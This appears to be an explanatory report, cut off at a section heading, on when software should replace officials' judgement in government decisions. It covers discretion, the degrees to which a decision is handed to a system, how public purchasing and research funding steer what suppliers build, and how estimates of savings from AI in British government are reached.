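# Automating Government Decisions: How Public Priorities Are Set and When a System Should Replace Human Judgement

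## What a government decision is and how it can be automated

Automated government decision-making is the use of software to make, or help make, public bodies' rulings about particular people and firms. In the 1960s and 1970s, agencies used computers mainly to store records and print letters, but they now also use them to decide cases. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that in the Netherlands in the mid-2010s, software settled about 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. The techniques now range from fixed rules that programmers write by hand to language models that read a case file and draft an answer. Governments also shape the field indirectly when they fund research, set savings targets or buy a product, because each of these choices rests on an assumption about which official judgements software can replace. Testing that assumption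 requires knowing what an official does in deciding a case and which part of that work the software takes over.

### The parts of a decision

An administrative decision is a ruling by a public body on one person's or firm's rights, duties, benefits or penalties. A particular taxpayer's assessment is an administrative decision, but the tax rate is not. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the term to any decision that can affect legal rights, privileges or interests, including decisions about permits, benefits, entry to the country, market approval for medicines and whether to investigate someone's conduct.

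Suppose Mrs Dale, who is 81 and has come home from hospital with a mended hip, asks her council for help. The law entitles her to the care she "reasonably needs to live safely at home". The council first has to find the facts, including whether she can wash and dress herself and who else lives in the house. It also has to interpret the rule, because "safely" might cover only falls and missed medicines or might cover loneliness too. Then it has to weigh her circumstances. Her adult son lives with her, which would normally reduce her need, but he works nights and sleeps through the morning, when she most needs help. Finally, the council has to choose a number of hours per week and give reasons clear enough for her to dispute.

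In practice these parts overlap, and an official who hears about the night shifts will go back for more facts. But they are separate skills. Australian officials have one manual for handling evidence and making findings of fact, the Administrative Review Council's *Best Practice Guide 3*, and another for writing statements of reasons, the Council's *Best Practice Guide* (2025). The parts can also be automated separately. When a child is born in the Netherlands, the municipality registers the birth and passes the data to the benefits agency, whose software prepares a claim for the parents to check. Nobody at the agency finds any facts in such a case, whether a person or software then makes the ruling.

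### Why officials have discretion

Discretion is the freedom the law leaves an official to choose among outcomes in a particular case. The Council of Europe's *The Administration and You* (2024) defines it similarly, as a power to choose from several legally admissible solutions the one the authority considers most appropriate. Discretion is narrower than judgement. An official needs judgement to decide whether Mrs Dale can dress herself, but that question has a right answer, while the question of whether she should get six hours or seven may not.

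Legislatures grant this freedom largely because they cannot foresee every case. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the American political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980) argued that it persists partly because some situations are too complicated to reduce to instructions, and some call for a response to the person as well as to the rule. People want a court to be impartial, for example, but also to notice what is unusual about the defendant. Lipsky added that discretion also supports public workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that their well-being depends on the worker in front of them.

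Lipsky studied frontline officials, the public employees who decide individual cases, and called them street-level bureaucrats. In an earlier paper, *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1969), he found that police officers, teachers and lower-court judges worked with too little time and information, under threat or challenge, and towards contradictory goals. They coped by simplifying. For example, a police officer breaking up a bar fight may arrest both men because there is no time to establish who started it. Judges with tens of thousands of cases a year set bail and sentences knowing little about the defendants. Lipsky argued that these shortcuts together make up the policy citizens experience, regardless of what the legislature wrote.

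Adding rules does not necessarily remove discretion. Welfare regulations in the United States were so bulky and changed so often that staff could enforce them only selectively. In December 1968 the Boston Housing Authority tried to integrate its housing projects by requiring staff to offer applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. The staff were overworked, and many wanted to protect the elderly white tenants they had always favoured. They told preferred applicants how to qualify as emergencies, while other people's files went missing. Part of the discretion that Lipsky described therefore came from workload and from rules that nobody could apply in full, rather than from the legislature. An agency that automates to remove this discretion may also remove the discretion that the legislature intended.

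Lipsky wrote in 1980 that society was not prepared to leave decisions about people to machines and programmed formats. By then, officials in one Dutch agency were doing little more than approving a computer's proposals.

### From street level to system level

That agency awarded student grants. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, used it as one of two cases to trace how large agencies change when they computerise, and distinguished three stages.

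At first the grants department was a street-level bureaucracy. Officials knew their students, phoned to ask how they were doing, and estimated the incomes of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. They also gave women less than men, reasoning that women could sew their own clothes. One head of department decided that a student could pay for his own education after seeing him arrive by car.

The department began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first for storage and printing. But it had to standardise each step before it could automate the next, and officers' discretion shrank each year until, in the early 1980s, they could only accept or reject the computer-generated decision. The Student Finance Act of 1986 then set out the whole assessment in detail. Staff typed in forms, the software calculated the award, and a person looked at the case only if the student objected. Bovens and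 Zouridis called this a screen-level bureaucracy. From about 1996, students began to enter their own data, and the rest came from other agencies' databases. In the resulting system-level bureaucracy, nobody routinely handles individual cases. Staff design and link systems, manage the process, answer questions and deal with objections.

Traffic fines went through most of the same changes all at once. Until 1990 a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. After 1990 cameras recorded the number plate and a central agency's computers issued a fixed fine. The missing sign no longer counted, because the new law did not allow for it. Both agencies acquired new law along with new machines. Software is good at applying a statute of the form "if these conditions hold, then this result follows", but bad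 at applying one that lists interests for an official to weigh. A government that wants to automate the second kind has to rewrite it first or, in effect, let programmers do so.

Automation moves discretion to the system's designers, who have to settle what a vague term will mean in code, which database counts as proof and what happens when two records disagree. The designers of the Dutch grant system interpreted the rules on travel expenses in a way that the administrative court rejected. When Zouridis and colleagues returned to the subject, they found that the shift of discretion to designers had gone further. In 2014 software decided 77 per cent of child-benefit applications, and officials saw the rest only if the system had flagged a fraud risk or if the case had a foreign element and data were missing. After years of additions to old code, even the agencies' own IT experts could hardly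 trace the decision rules in the child-benefit and income-tax systems. Data analysts had also gained discretion, for instance in choosing which patterns should make a tax return look suspicious.

However, a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar, which Zouridis and colleagues discuss, found that officials in system-level agencies still interpreted and made choices, though less visibly. Even officials who cannot change a result can sometimes change what goes into the form. Ministers and senior managers formally approve what the designers propose, but Zouridis and colleagues ask for more evidence on how closely they examine it. The account is also limited to "decision factories" that process thousands of similar files under detailed law, and Bovens and Zouridis left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would follow. Home care lies somewhere in between, because applications arrive in bulk but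 the law states a goal and the facts depend on each applicant's circumstances at home.

### Three techniques

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts the software into five types by what officials and citizens can do with it, though three groups are enough for most purposes.

Coded rules are software that applies fixed if-then conditions or point scores written by people. Suppose Mrs Dale's council scores five activities (washing, dressing, cooking, moving about the house, taking medicines) from 0 for no help needed to 2 for full help. A total of 3 to 5 points gives four hours of help a week, 6 to 8 points gives eight, and 9 or 10 gives fourteen. If another adult lives in the home, the software halves the hours. Mrs Dale scores 2, 1, 2, 1 and 1, which makes 7 points and eight hours, halved to four because her son lives with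 her. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but they could still dispute the choice to make "another adult in the home" a yes-or-no question, which prevents the software from taking her son's night shifts into account.

A predictive score is a number estimated from past cases that ranks people by the likelihood of some outcome. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses one to rate families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. The score is calculated with logistic regression, a statistical method whose weights an auditor can read. Even experts cannot follow the learned logic of more complex models, such as deep neural networks, so they have to test these models by observing how they behave. A council might use a score to estimate Mrs Dale's chance of entering a nursing home within a year and place her at 6 out of 10, but someone must still decide how many hours of care a 6 should give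 her.

A language-model agent is a system built on a large language model that reads documents and takes several steps towards a goal. Estonia is developing its public-service chatbot, Bürokratt, in this direction, so that it can query government databases to answer citizens. For Mrs Dale, an agent might read the hospital's discharge letter, find her son's shifts in a nurse's note and draft a recommendation of seven hours, with reasons. Of the three techniques, it comes closest to handling all five parts of the decision. But its fluency is a hazard because, as Rystrøm and colleagues point out, the explanation a language model writes need not reflect what produced its answer.

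### Four degrees of hand-over

How much judgement an official keeps is a separate question from which technique the system uses. Canada's guide distinguishes full from partial automation, but its "partial" category covers everything from a summary on an officer's screen to a final decision by the system that an officer then reviews. Designing a process requires finer distinctions. Throughout the table below, the software applies the council's points table and gives a result of four hours. The official has visited the house and thinks the right figure is seven, which is the full eight hours minus one for the evening meals that the son can cook.

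| Degree of hand-over | What the official can do | Mrs Dale's weekly hours |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Sees the system's figure, enters his own and writes the reasons | 7 |
| Default result | Lets the system's figure go out, or changes it and justifies the change | 4 or 7 |
| Result with limited override | Corrects wrong facts; otherwise adds at most one hour | 5 |
| Full automation | Nothing, unless she objects | 4 |

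Advice is also known as decision support. A default result leaves the official with the same legal power as advice does, but departing from it takes more effort. If he has fifteen cases in a day of seven and a half hours, he can spend thirty minutes on each. If every change to a default takes twenty minutes of extra writing, three changes use up the time for two more applicants. Lipsky's account gives good reason to expect that officials will leave most defaults unchanged. An override is an official's power to replace the system's result with a different one. Here the council has limited that power, so the official can know the right answer and be unable to issue it. He has no wrong fact to correct, because the entry for "another adult in the home" is accurate. In a fully automated decision, no person substantially considers the case before the letter goes out. By that test, the decisions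 of Dutch grant officers in the early 1980s may already have been fully automated, if all the officers did was press a button.

The technique used and the degree of automation vary independently, so a plain points table can remove more human judgement than an advanced model. An official can disagree with a language-model agent that only recommends seven hours, but no official is involved when the points table is fully automated. According to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation* (2025), Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated automatic decisions that cancelled people's income support without considering their circumstances, which even simple software can do.

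The Canadian government draws a similar conclusion and applies its directive to simple rule-based systems as well as to AI, provided they assist or replace judgement. The directive would cover a points table devised by council staff, but not a check that applicants are at least 18 if the regulation plainly requires it. Excluding the age check is sensible, but this test is likely to miss changes that a legislature makes to a statute to suit the software, as the Dutch did for student grants, because the rewritten statute may leave no judgement for the software to replace.

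Officials may also exercise less judgement when a system only advises them. Groothuis and Svensson, cited by Bovens and Zouridis, studied comparable agencies and found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where expert systems (software that encodes specialists' rules) supported them fully. Most errors occurred where the support was incomplete and officials relied on it too heavily. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output when other evidence should have led to doubt. The degree of hand-over written into a procedure therefore limits how much judgement officials can exercise, but they may exercise much less.

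It also has to be settled for each part of the decision. The council could leave the choice of hours to its official and use a language-model agent only to summarise the documents. If the summary mentions a son at home but omits his night shifts, an official who has not visited will probably choose four hours himself.

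## How research funding and purchasing steer what gets automated

Mrs Dale's council can hand a decision to software only if someone has built software that can make it. What suppliers build depends partly on what they expect governments to buy, what data they can get and which research attracts grants. Under the economic theory of directed technical change, incentives, including public spending, influence which kinds of technology people invent. A ministry can therefore change how councils decide on home care by changing which products are worth developing, even if it issues no rule about those decisions.

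### How spending changes what firms build

Suppose a software firm could develop one of two products for councils. The first calculates an applicant's care hours and issues the decision. The second gathers hospital letters and nurses' notes for an official, who then visits the applicant. Each costs £2 million to develop and sells for £100,000 per council. The firm expects to sell the first to 25 councils, for a profit of £0.5 million, and the second to 30, for a profit of £1 million, so it builds the second.

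Suppose the ministry announces, before the firm has started work, that it will judge councils by the staff hours they save. The firm revises its forecast to 35 buyers for the calculator and 18 for the document gatherer, which would mean a profit of £1.5 million on the calculator and a loss of £0.2 million on the document gatherer. The firm therefore changes its plans before any council has bought anything. A research grant for the document gatherer could counter this, but it would have to reach £1.7 million to make the two products equally profitable. If the ministry also lets suppliers train a model on 200,000 past awards, the calculator becomes cheaper to build. The document gatherer gains less, because nobody has a comparable record of what officials noticed on visits and left off the form.

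The effect can outlast the policy. Once the firm has sold the calculator, it has the code, customers and engineers who know the product, so the next version would cost only £0.8 million, while the document gatherer would still cost £2 million. Even if the ministry drops its target and demand returns to 25 buyers for the calculator and 30 for the document gatherer, the calculator would earn £1.7 million and the document gatherer £1 million. The firm will not build the document gatherer without a grant of at least £0.7 million, even though more councils want it. Economists use the term path dependence for the way early choices make later choices in the same direction cheaper.

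Public money can strongly affect demand for a technology. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) cites the HITECH Act of 2009, which used payments and penalties to get American hospitals to adopt electronic health records. The share of hospitals with such records rose from about 10 per cent to nearly all in less than a decade. Because electronic records already existed, the case shows that governments can speed up the spread of a technology, but it does not show whether they can change what people invent.

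Grants affect invention more directly than purchasing does. Until very recently, the US federal government funded about a fifth of the country's research and development, and this money built up a base of specialists and research centres as well as supporting individual projects. The government's influence on AI research has weakened, since industry hired nearly 70 per cent of new American AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. For decision software, purchasing probably gives governments more influence than grants do, because hardly anyone else needs a program for making decisions about home care.

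### Do markets automate too much?

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, three economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, think that AI developers put too much effort into replacing workers. They call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They argue that expertise earns good pay only when a valuable task requires it and few people have it. American air traffic controllers and school crossing guards both work to prevent collisions, but controllers typically earn about $145,000 a year and guards around $40,000. The guards earn less because almost any able-bodied adult can learn their job in one to three days.

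They sort new technologies into five kinds. The last column of the table adds an illustration from home care.

| Kind of technology | Example from Acemoglu and colleagues | Their verdict | Home-care illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting: workers do their present tasks faster | Electric cable stripper in place of a hand tool | Ambiguous | Dictation software for visit notes |
| Capital-augmenting: machines do their present tasks better | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Ambiguous | Faster search of care records |
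| Automation: machines take over workers' tasks | Cable-installing robot | Not pro-worker | Software that sets the hours and sends the letter |
| Expertise-levelling: less expert workers take on experts' tasks | Oximeter, which lets a technician read blood oxygen without a laboratory | Ambiguous | Agent that guides a clerk through a social worker's assessment |
| New task-creating: workers do things nobody did before | Ethernet and fibre-optic networks | Pro-worker | Fall sensors whose data officials learn to use in planning care |

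Most real products mix these kinds, and the same product can fall under different headings depending on its use. One of the paper's examples is the decision whether to grant a patent. Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office used to spend up to a day searching thousands of documents for earlier inventions. A tool called More Like This now finds documents that resemble one the examiner has marked as relevant, even if they use different words. By June 2024, almost 80 per cent of examiners had used at least one AI search feature. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call the tool pro-worker, provided examiners use it to make deeper comparisons. If they merely get through the same work faster, it only saves labour. Which happens will depend a good deal on how many applications managers expect each examiner to clear.

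The three economists trace the excess of automation partly to the firms that buy it. Managers may automate to reduce their dependence on a union. A firm whose staff earn more than they could elsewhere can also gain by making them replaceable, even if total output falls, as long as the owners' share grows by more than the loss. Developers then build what these customers want. The leading AI companies already have the skills and sales channels for automation, start-ups often hope to sell to those companies, and many AI researchers regard a machine that surpasses people at everything as the field's highest goal. The American tax code also encourages automation by taxing the hiring of workers more heavily than investment in software. The economists explain why all this might produce too much automation better than they show that it has. They rely on anecdotal evidence and concede that no authoritative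 estimates exist.

Part of the argument does not apply to government, since a benefits agency has no shareholders. But a finance ministry can create a similar incentive if it counts every abolished post as a saving and gives no credit for better decisions. A staffing target such as New Zealand's may have that effect. The paper also argues that AI works better as a collaborator than as a replacement, because automation has to be nearly flawless to be useful. That judgement was about the systems of early 2026 and becomes weaker as models improve, but the argument about incentives does not depend on it.

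Several of the paper's nine proposals concern public money. Governments pay 43 per cent of American health spending and 92 per cent of school spending, so they could set objectives for AI in both fields and buy tools that meet them. They would need an advisory AI division, because agencies lack staff who can judge the products. The paper also proposes grants for research on how people and AI systems work together, since some combinations do worse than the person or the system alone. And it says agencies should run prize competitions, as the Pentagon's research agency DARPA does, instead of signing contracts that specify the product in advance. Mrs Dale's council could, for instance, give a prize to the supplier whose software led to the fewest awards that a panel of experienced assessors would change, whether or not the software set the hours itself. Such competition involves many publicly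 funded failures, however, and Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that these would be politically acceptable in America.

The economist Joshua Gans replied that nobody seems to know what pro-worker AI is, including the paper's authors. He argued that expertise is valuable because it is scarce, and a tool that expands workers' capabilities makes it more common. Universal schooling likewise took away the advantage of people who could already read, yet nobody calls it bad for workers. He also thinks the consequences of a technology are too hard to predict. For example, the paper presents a classroom assistant as good for teachers, but the assistant might allow less skilled people to teach. Gans would start from a cost the market fails to price, as economists do with pollution, and he could not see how most of the nine proposals followed from such a cost.

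The scarcity objection is less damaging than it first appears, because expertise can become both more common and more valuable if demand for it grows faster than supply. "Data scientist" was not a job title until 2008, but 246,000 Americans held the job in 2024, with median earnings of $113,000. Classifying a technology as "ambiguous" does not condemn it either, since the term means only that some workers gain while others lose. Gans's point about prediction is stronger. The paper itself compares an app that coaches cleaners with the one Amazon uses to manage delivery drivers, and attributes the difference to intention rather than technology. If that is right, a grant committee cannot identify pro-worker AI by reading the technical part of a proposal.

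His demand that a market failure justify intervention is weaker when the government is the customer, because an agency that buys decision software has to specify what it wants, and any specification favours some products over others. But "pro-worker" would be a poor specification. Mrs Dale needs the right number of hours, a prompt answer and reasons that she can dispute, and a tool that raises the value of social workers' expertise may not provide these. The proposals for prizes and for research on collaboration are stronger, because a buyer can test their results without first deciding which technologies are good for workers.

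### Evidence from Chinese police contracts

That paper's case for steering is mostly theoretical. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) looks for evidence in China's facial-recognition industry that a government contract changes what a firm later develops for other customers. A police force that hires a firm to match faces gives it access to video from street cameras. The firm can train an algorithm on the video, then reuse the data or the algorithm in a product that shops use to track customers. But the contract could also hold back commercial work by tying up engineers, so its overall effect was not obvious in advance.

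The economists identified 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial-recognition software and linked them to nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They measured output by counting the new software and major upgrades that firms must register with a ministry. A neural network trained on 13,000 hand-labelled descriptions sorted the products into commercial, government and general use, and identified the intended customer correctly in about 72 per cent of test cases. The economists called a police contract data-rich if the agency's prefecture had an above-median number of newer surveillance cameras per resident when the agency awarded the contract, and data-scarce otherwise.

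Firms that win police contracts differ from firms that do not, so the study compared winners with other winners. Among firms whose first government contract came from a public security agency, 387 received a data-rich contract and 532 a data-scarce one. In simplified form, the model for a firm's cumulative software releases in each half-year is:

releases = firm's usual level + level common to that period + effect of any police contract + extra effect of a data-rich contract + error

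Three years after a data-scarce contract, firms had produced an estimated 5.8 additional commercial products because of it, compared with 7.7 after a data-rich contract. The difference of 1.9 products, or 20.2 per cent of the level before the contract, is the estimated effect of the richer data, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 2.9 products, calculated from the standard error. The difference fluctuated in the earlier periods, at about 1.0 product after one year, 0.5 after eighteen months and 0.8 after two years. Data-rich contracts also led to 2.9 more government products than data-scarce ones over the three years, an increase of 51.9 per cent, so the firms did not sacrifice one kind of work for the other.

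The most serious rival explanation is that better firms won the data-rich contracts. The firms that won them were older and had more capital, $35.3 million on average against $19.9 million for the others. But the two groups' output had not been diverging before the contracts, and the result held when the economists controlled for age, funding and earlier output. It also held when they controlled for the contract's value, local income and the tasks involved, when they excluded Beijing and Shanghai, and when they included only firms whose first contract came from outside their home province. The prestige of a police contract might also help a firm, so they checked subsidiaries of groups that had already won one, where prestige should matter less, and still found an effect.

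The design is strong, but the study used the number of cameras as a proxy for data and did not observe how much footage each firm received or reused. The number of releases is also a poor measure of quality, though the estimate barely changed when Beraja and colleagues counted only major versions. They add that giving data to selected firms may discourage competitors, in which case the industry as a whole would gain less than the selected firms did.

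They expect the mechanism to apply to health records and satellite data, where governments also hold most of the information. Governments hold most of the data for welfare and licensing software too, but a firm with a model of care needs has fewer private customers, perhaps insurers, than a facial-recognition firm, which can sell to shops. Its contract or privacy law may also forbid it to reuse the data. Coded rules need little training data, so the effect would mainly apply to predictive scores and language-model agents.

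The greatest difference is in what the data record. There is a correct answer to whether two photographs show the same person, but a file of past care awards shows what officials decided, including decisions made using the shortcuts that Lipsky found among overworked staff. A supplier with 200,000 such files could become very good at predicting awards without learning whether they were right. The Chinese results therefore make it plausible that firms would develop more decision software if they had access to government records, but they give no reason to expect that software to decide well.

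### What current programmes ask for

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which Matt Clifford prepared for ministers, starts partly from public problems. It recommends an AI lead for each of the government's five "missions" to identify where AI could help and consider users' needs from the outset. But its heading for public services is about adopting AI, and it describes AI as potentially the biggest single lever for delivering the missions. Under its "Scan > Pilot > Scale" method, officials survey what AI can do, run quick pilots with "robust evaluation" and published results, and then spread the successful ones with central funding. The plan also explicitly aims to influence which technologies are developed, urging government to buy as a "market shaper" and to collect new data in strategically important areas. The UK government (2025) accepted all 50 recommendations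 and promised that public servants would spend less time on administration.

A year later the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report, counted 38 of the 50 actions as met and stated the aim of making Britain the fastest country in the G7 to adopt AI. Many of its figures measure activity. AI assists with a third of the health service's chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans, and 1,000 officials in 22 local authorities have a tool that writes up meetings. Some measure results, such as a halving of treatment time for stroke patients.

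The progress report also covers a tender and a research call, which show how broad aims become requests to suppliers. The tender, published in November 2025, was for an "AI augmented decision-making tool" for planning officers. Its first goal is to halve the time taken to process the simplest applications, and its longer-term ambition is "near-instant decisions". The tender starts from a public problem, slow planning, but its measure of success is speed. The tool's name suggests that it would support officials' decisions, but an official cannot properly consider an application in an instant, so near-instant decisions would probably have to be fully automated.

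The research call came from the National Data Library, a programme with over £100 million to make public data available. The programme invited researchers and firms to propose datasets so that it could learn what public data they want. Because the call starts from demand for data, it offers a milder version of the incentive that Chinese police contracts created.

The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* identifies slow adoption, especially in large organisations, as the bottleneck to realising AI's potential, and calls for a "try-first" culture in American industry. Federal agencies are to give language models to all employees whose work could benefit, and a group of agencies that serve the public is to pilot AI to improve their services. The Defense Department is to list workflows for automation and, once it has automated one successfully, try to switch to the AI version permanently as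 soon as practicable. The plan does not define success here, which matters more because the switch is meant to be permanent. Elsewhere it sets better measures, including how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks in fields such as health care. It would also fund research into why models produce particular outputs, which agencies would need if they had to explain a decision.

The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) centres on an "AI first policy", under which organisations consider AI as a possible solution whenever they make strategic or policy decisions, and weigh its benefits and risks. It also encourages public bodies to buy European and open-source products. Luxinnovation's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025), a briefing from Luxembourg's innovation agency, presents the strategy as a response to low use of AI, which 13.5 per cent of European businesses were using at the time.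 Lewis Silkin's *Apply AI* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that a new AI Observatory will develop performance indicators, so the Commission announced the policy before it had settled how to judge the results.

Government spending on AI is growing. According to the Open Contracting Partnership's *Is your government ready to buy AI?*, British public bodies awarded 521 AI contracts worth £1.17 billion in 2025, twice the previous year's spending. The average contract was worth about £2.2 million. American federal agencies committed $5.6 billion to AI projects between 2022 and 2024. Acemoglu and colleagues report that the federal government also spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research and development in the same years.

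These totals cover everything from scanners to chatbots, so they do not show how much was spent on software for administrative decisions. They also do not show that national plans caused the rise. British spending doubled in the year of the action plan, but AI products were also improving quickly. The British fund for innovation in AI assurance, which means checking that systems work as claimed, is worth £11 million, less than 1 per cent of the value of the 2025 contracts. The country's AI Security Institute received £240 million, but it focuses mainly on advanced models rather than the products that councils buy.

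### Assumptions that enter with the money

A target for faster decisions can rest on the assumption that human work causes the delay. Suppose a simple planning application takes 40 working days. Neighbours have 25 days to comment, the applicant takes 5 to supply a missing drawing, and the file waits 10 in the officer's queue before she spends five hours on it. Software that halves those five hours saves almost nothing on that application. If every officer works twice as fast, the queue may disappear, but the application still takes about 30 days. Any further cut would have to come from changing the consultation period or rejecting incomplete applications at the start, and neither requires AI. In an office where the queue takes 30 of the 40 days, the software might be the best remedy. An agency can tell which case it is in by timing each stage before it writes the tender.

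Funders may also favour tasks that they can measure. The UK government supports its case with reports that AI assistants save employees up to 20 per cent of their time and that drafting tools cut document production times by 20 to 80 per cent. Time spent on a document is easier to measure than the value of the visit on which an official learns that Mrs Dale's son works nights, so a business case based on time will tend to treat the visit as a cost.

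Another assumption is that discretion is merely inconsistency. If one official gives Mrs Dale six hours and another gives her seven, one may have made a mistake, the law may allow both answers, or the second may have learned something that the first did not. A supplier whose contract rewards uniform results has no reason to distinguish these explanations. The assumption is harmless for some tasks, such as reading a site boundary from a planning document, because there is a correct answer. The UK government expects Extract, its tool for turning planning documents into data, to make that process more reliable. The assumption becomes dangerous when a buyer applies the same standard to the decision itself.

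Finally, a programme can count adoption itself as success. The number of X-rays that AI helped to read does not measure how many cancers doctors found, or whether they found them sooner. Counts of systems also leave out what the systems do to people. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (Dedyaev, 2026) compared 30 American cases and found that federal agencies mostly used AI for surveillance, enforcement and oversight, while cities mostly used it to run services. The sample is small and Dedyaev does not claim that it is representative, but a rise in adoption could mean more of either kind of use.

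The British and American plans both list adoption as an aim, which is direct evidence for the last of these assumptions. The targets officials chose suggest that they blame delay on staff, overvalue what they can count or mistake discretion for inconsistency, but this is an inference, and a careful buyer can avoid all three errors while working under the same plan. The evidence on influence is also incomplete. American subsidies spread the use of electronic health records, and Chinese police data led firms to produce more commercial software, but neither case shows that an adoption target leads suppliers to replace officials rather than support them. The procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells, in *The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*, expects the plan, together with tight budgets and demands for productivity, to put AI at the top of public bodies' agenda. This is an informed forecast about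 agencies' priorities, but it doesn't cover which products they will choose.

### The case for an adoption target

Some agencies will not change without pressure. Officials are more likely to be criticised for introducing a system that fails than for keeping a slow paper process, even if the delays do more harm. The UK government found good uses of AI across the public sector, but they were often small and isolated from one another. The US government blames slow adoption in fields such as health care on distrust, complex regulation and unclear standards. US hospitals could have bought electronic record systems before 2009, but most did so only after the federal government introduced payments and penalties. A target for adopting AI can also give staff practice in judging AI products, which is hard to get from a vendor's demonstration.

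This argument is strongest for tools that leave the ruling with the official, such as document search, because an agency can easily abandon them if they disappoint. It is weaker for systems that issue decisions, where the people harmed by a bad choice are applicants who had no part in it. The wording of the target also matters. The European Commissioner Henna Virkkunen asked public bodies to "always first consider AI solutions" in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy*. An agency can meet that duty by considering AI carefully and declining it, but it could not meet a quota for automated decisions that way. The Open Contracting Partnership advises governments to buy outcomes rather than a specific technology, and a ministry could apply the same principle to its target. It could require every council to test at least one way of shortening its care assessments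 within a year, with AI among the options, and to publish the waiting times and the number of awards corrected on review, before and after the change.

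## Estimating what automation will save

Before an agency can buy software for its decisions, it usually has to promise a saving in a business case, the document that justifies spending by comparing a project's expected benefits with its costs. Most headline estimates of savings from AI in government use the same method. Analysts list the tasks or transactions that officials handle, rate how much of each one software could take over, and multiply the time this would free by a wage. The ratings and the time figures are often guesses.

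### From a list of tasks to a headline

In *AI for bureaucratic productivity*, a study for the Alan Turing Institute, Straub, Hashem and colleagues (2024) applied the first two steps to British central government. They counted 377 services, which handle about 965 million transactions a year, including more than 600 million checks on whether a vehicle is taxed. After excluding services that only provide information and a few that they could not classify, they were left with 201 services that require a decision, with 143 million transactions a year.

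For each of the 201, a researcher read the public web page, inferred what officials had to do behind it, and chose matching tasks from an international list of 193. The researchers classed each task as routine or non-routine and calculated a score, which after rescaling amounts to:

automatability = number of routine tasks ÷ number of all tasks

Services that scored at least 0.75 counted as highly automatable, and they handled 84 per cent of the 143 million transactions, or about 120 million. Saving one minute on each of these would free 2 million hours, or about 1,200 years of full-time work. At £30 an hour, that is worth £60 million a year.

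The minute is an illustration, since nobody timed the work. The score also gives every task equal weight. Suppose Mrs Dale's care assessment has eight tasks, and six are routine ones that take five minutes each, such as recording her application and filing the letter. The other two are the home visit, which takes 90 minutes, and weighing what the official learned there, which takes 30. The assessment scores 0.75 because six of its eight tasks are routine, so it counts as highly automatable, yet those six tasks take only 30 of its 150 minutes. Straub and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that they could not tell how much of the work software already did. For example, they rated every service of the driver licensing agency as highly automatable, but more than 80 per cent of the agency's services were already online.

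The Tony Blair Institute's *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024) covers the whole British public sector, which has a wage bill of £240 billion, and estimates far larger savings. The think tank took task descriptions from O*NET, an American database of occupations, and used a language model to rate how far AI could perform each task. It concluded that AI could save a fifth of public workers' time. It then excluded 2.3 million people in short-staffed professions such as nursing, assuming they would use the time saved to cut their unpaid overtime. The remaining savings came to a sixth of all working time, worth £41 billion a year, or £37 billion after running costs.

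404 Media's *AI Finds That AI Is Great In New Garbage Research* attacked the Tony Blair Institute for basing its estimate on the output of GPT-4. The institute had defended the practice as a form of "wisdom of the crowd", because a model's training data reflect what many people know. *ChatGPT on ChatGPT*, by Wang, Kiran and colleagues, also used GPT-4, to rate 1,022 tasks in American public-sector jobs. The Turing researchers, too, rated tasks without watching anyone do them, so the objection to using a model is weaker than it sounds. A newer model would probably rate more tasks as feasible, and be right, but it would still lack data on how long officials in a particular office spend on each one.

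The UK government puts the savings at more than £45 billion a year, or 4 to 7 per cent of public spending, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)'s *State of digital government review* (2025). A written answer to Parliament, DSIT's *Electronic Government* (2025), divides this into £36 billion from automating routine tasks, £4 billion from moving services online and £6 billion from reducing fraud. Analysts studied the civil service and scaled the results up to the wider public sector, so the total depends on how similar civil servants' work is to that of other public sector workers, such as nurses. The government had not yet worked out how much investment the savings would require. In a second answer, six weeks later, DSIT confirmed that the total includes both cash savings and benefits that release no cash, but gave no breakdown.

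Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* reports that Laura Gilbert, formerly the government's head of AI, told MPs that the method for estimating the savings was "perfectly good" but also "a guess". The House of Commons science committee was harsher in its June 2026 report, which Beyond the Vote summarises in *Rewiring the state* (2026). The summary lists the unsupported £45 billion claim under "hype".

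The three estimates treat quality, checking and freed time differently:

| Estimate | Quality of the work | Time spent checking | Use of the freed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straub and colleagues | Not measured | Not deducted | Tasks that need human judgement |
| Tony Blair Institute | Better outcomes in short-staffed professions | Absent from the main costs listed | Less overtime in those professions; elsewhere, job cuts or reinvestment |
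| Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Less fraud and error | No figure given | A "sizable proportion" becomes cash |

The last column matters most to a finance ministry. The Tony Blair Institute acknowledges that the saving it estimates would lower the wage bill only if the government cut about a million jobs. Otherwise the country would get more or better services for the same money, which may be the wiser choice.

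### What trials of AI assistants found

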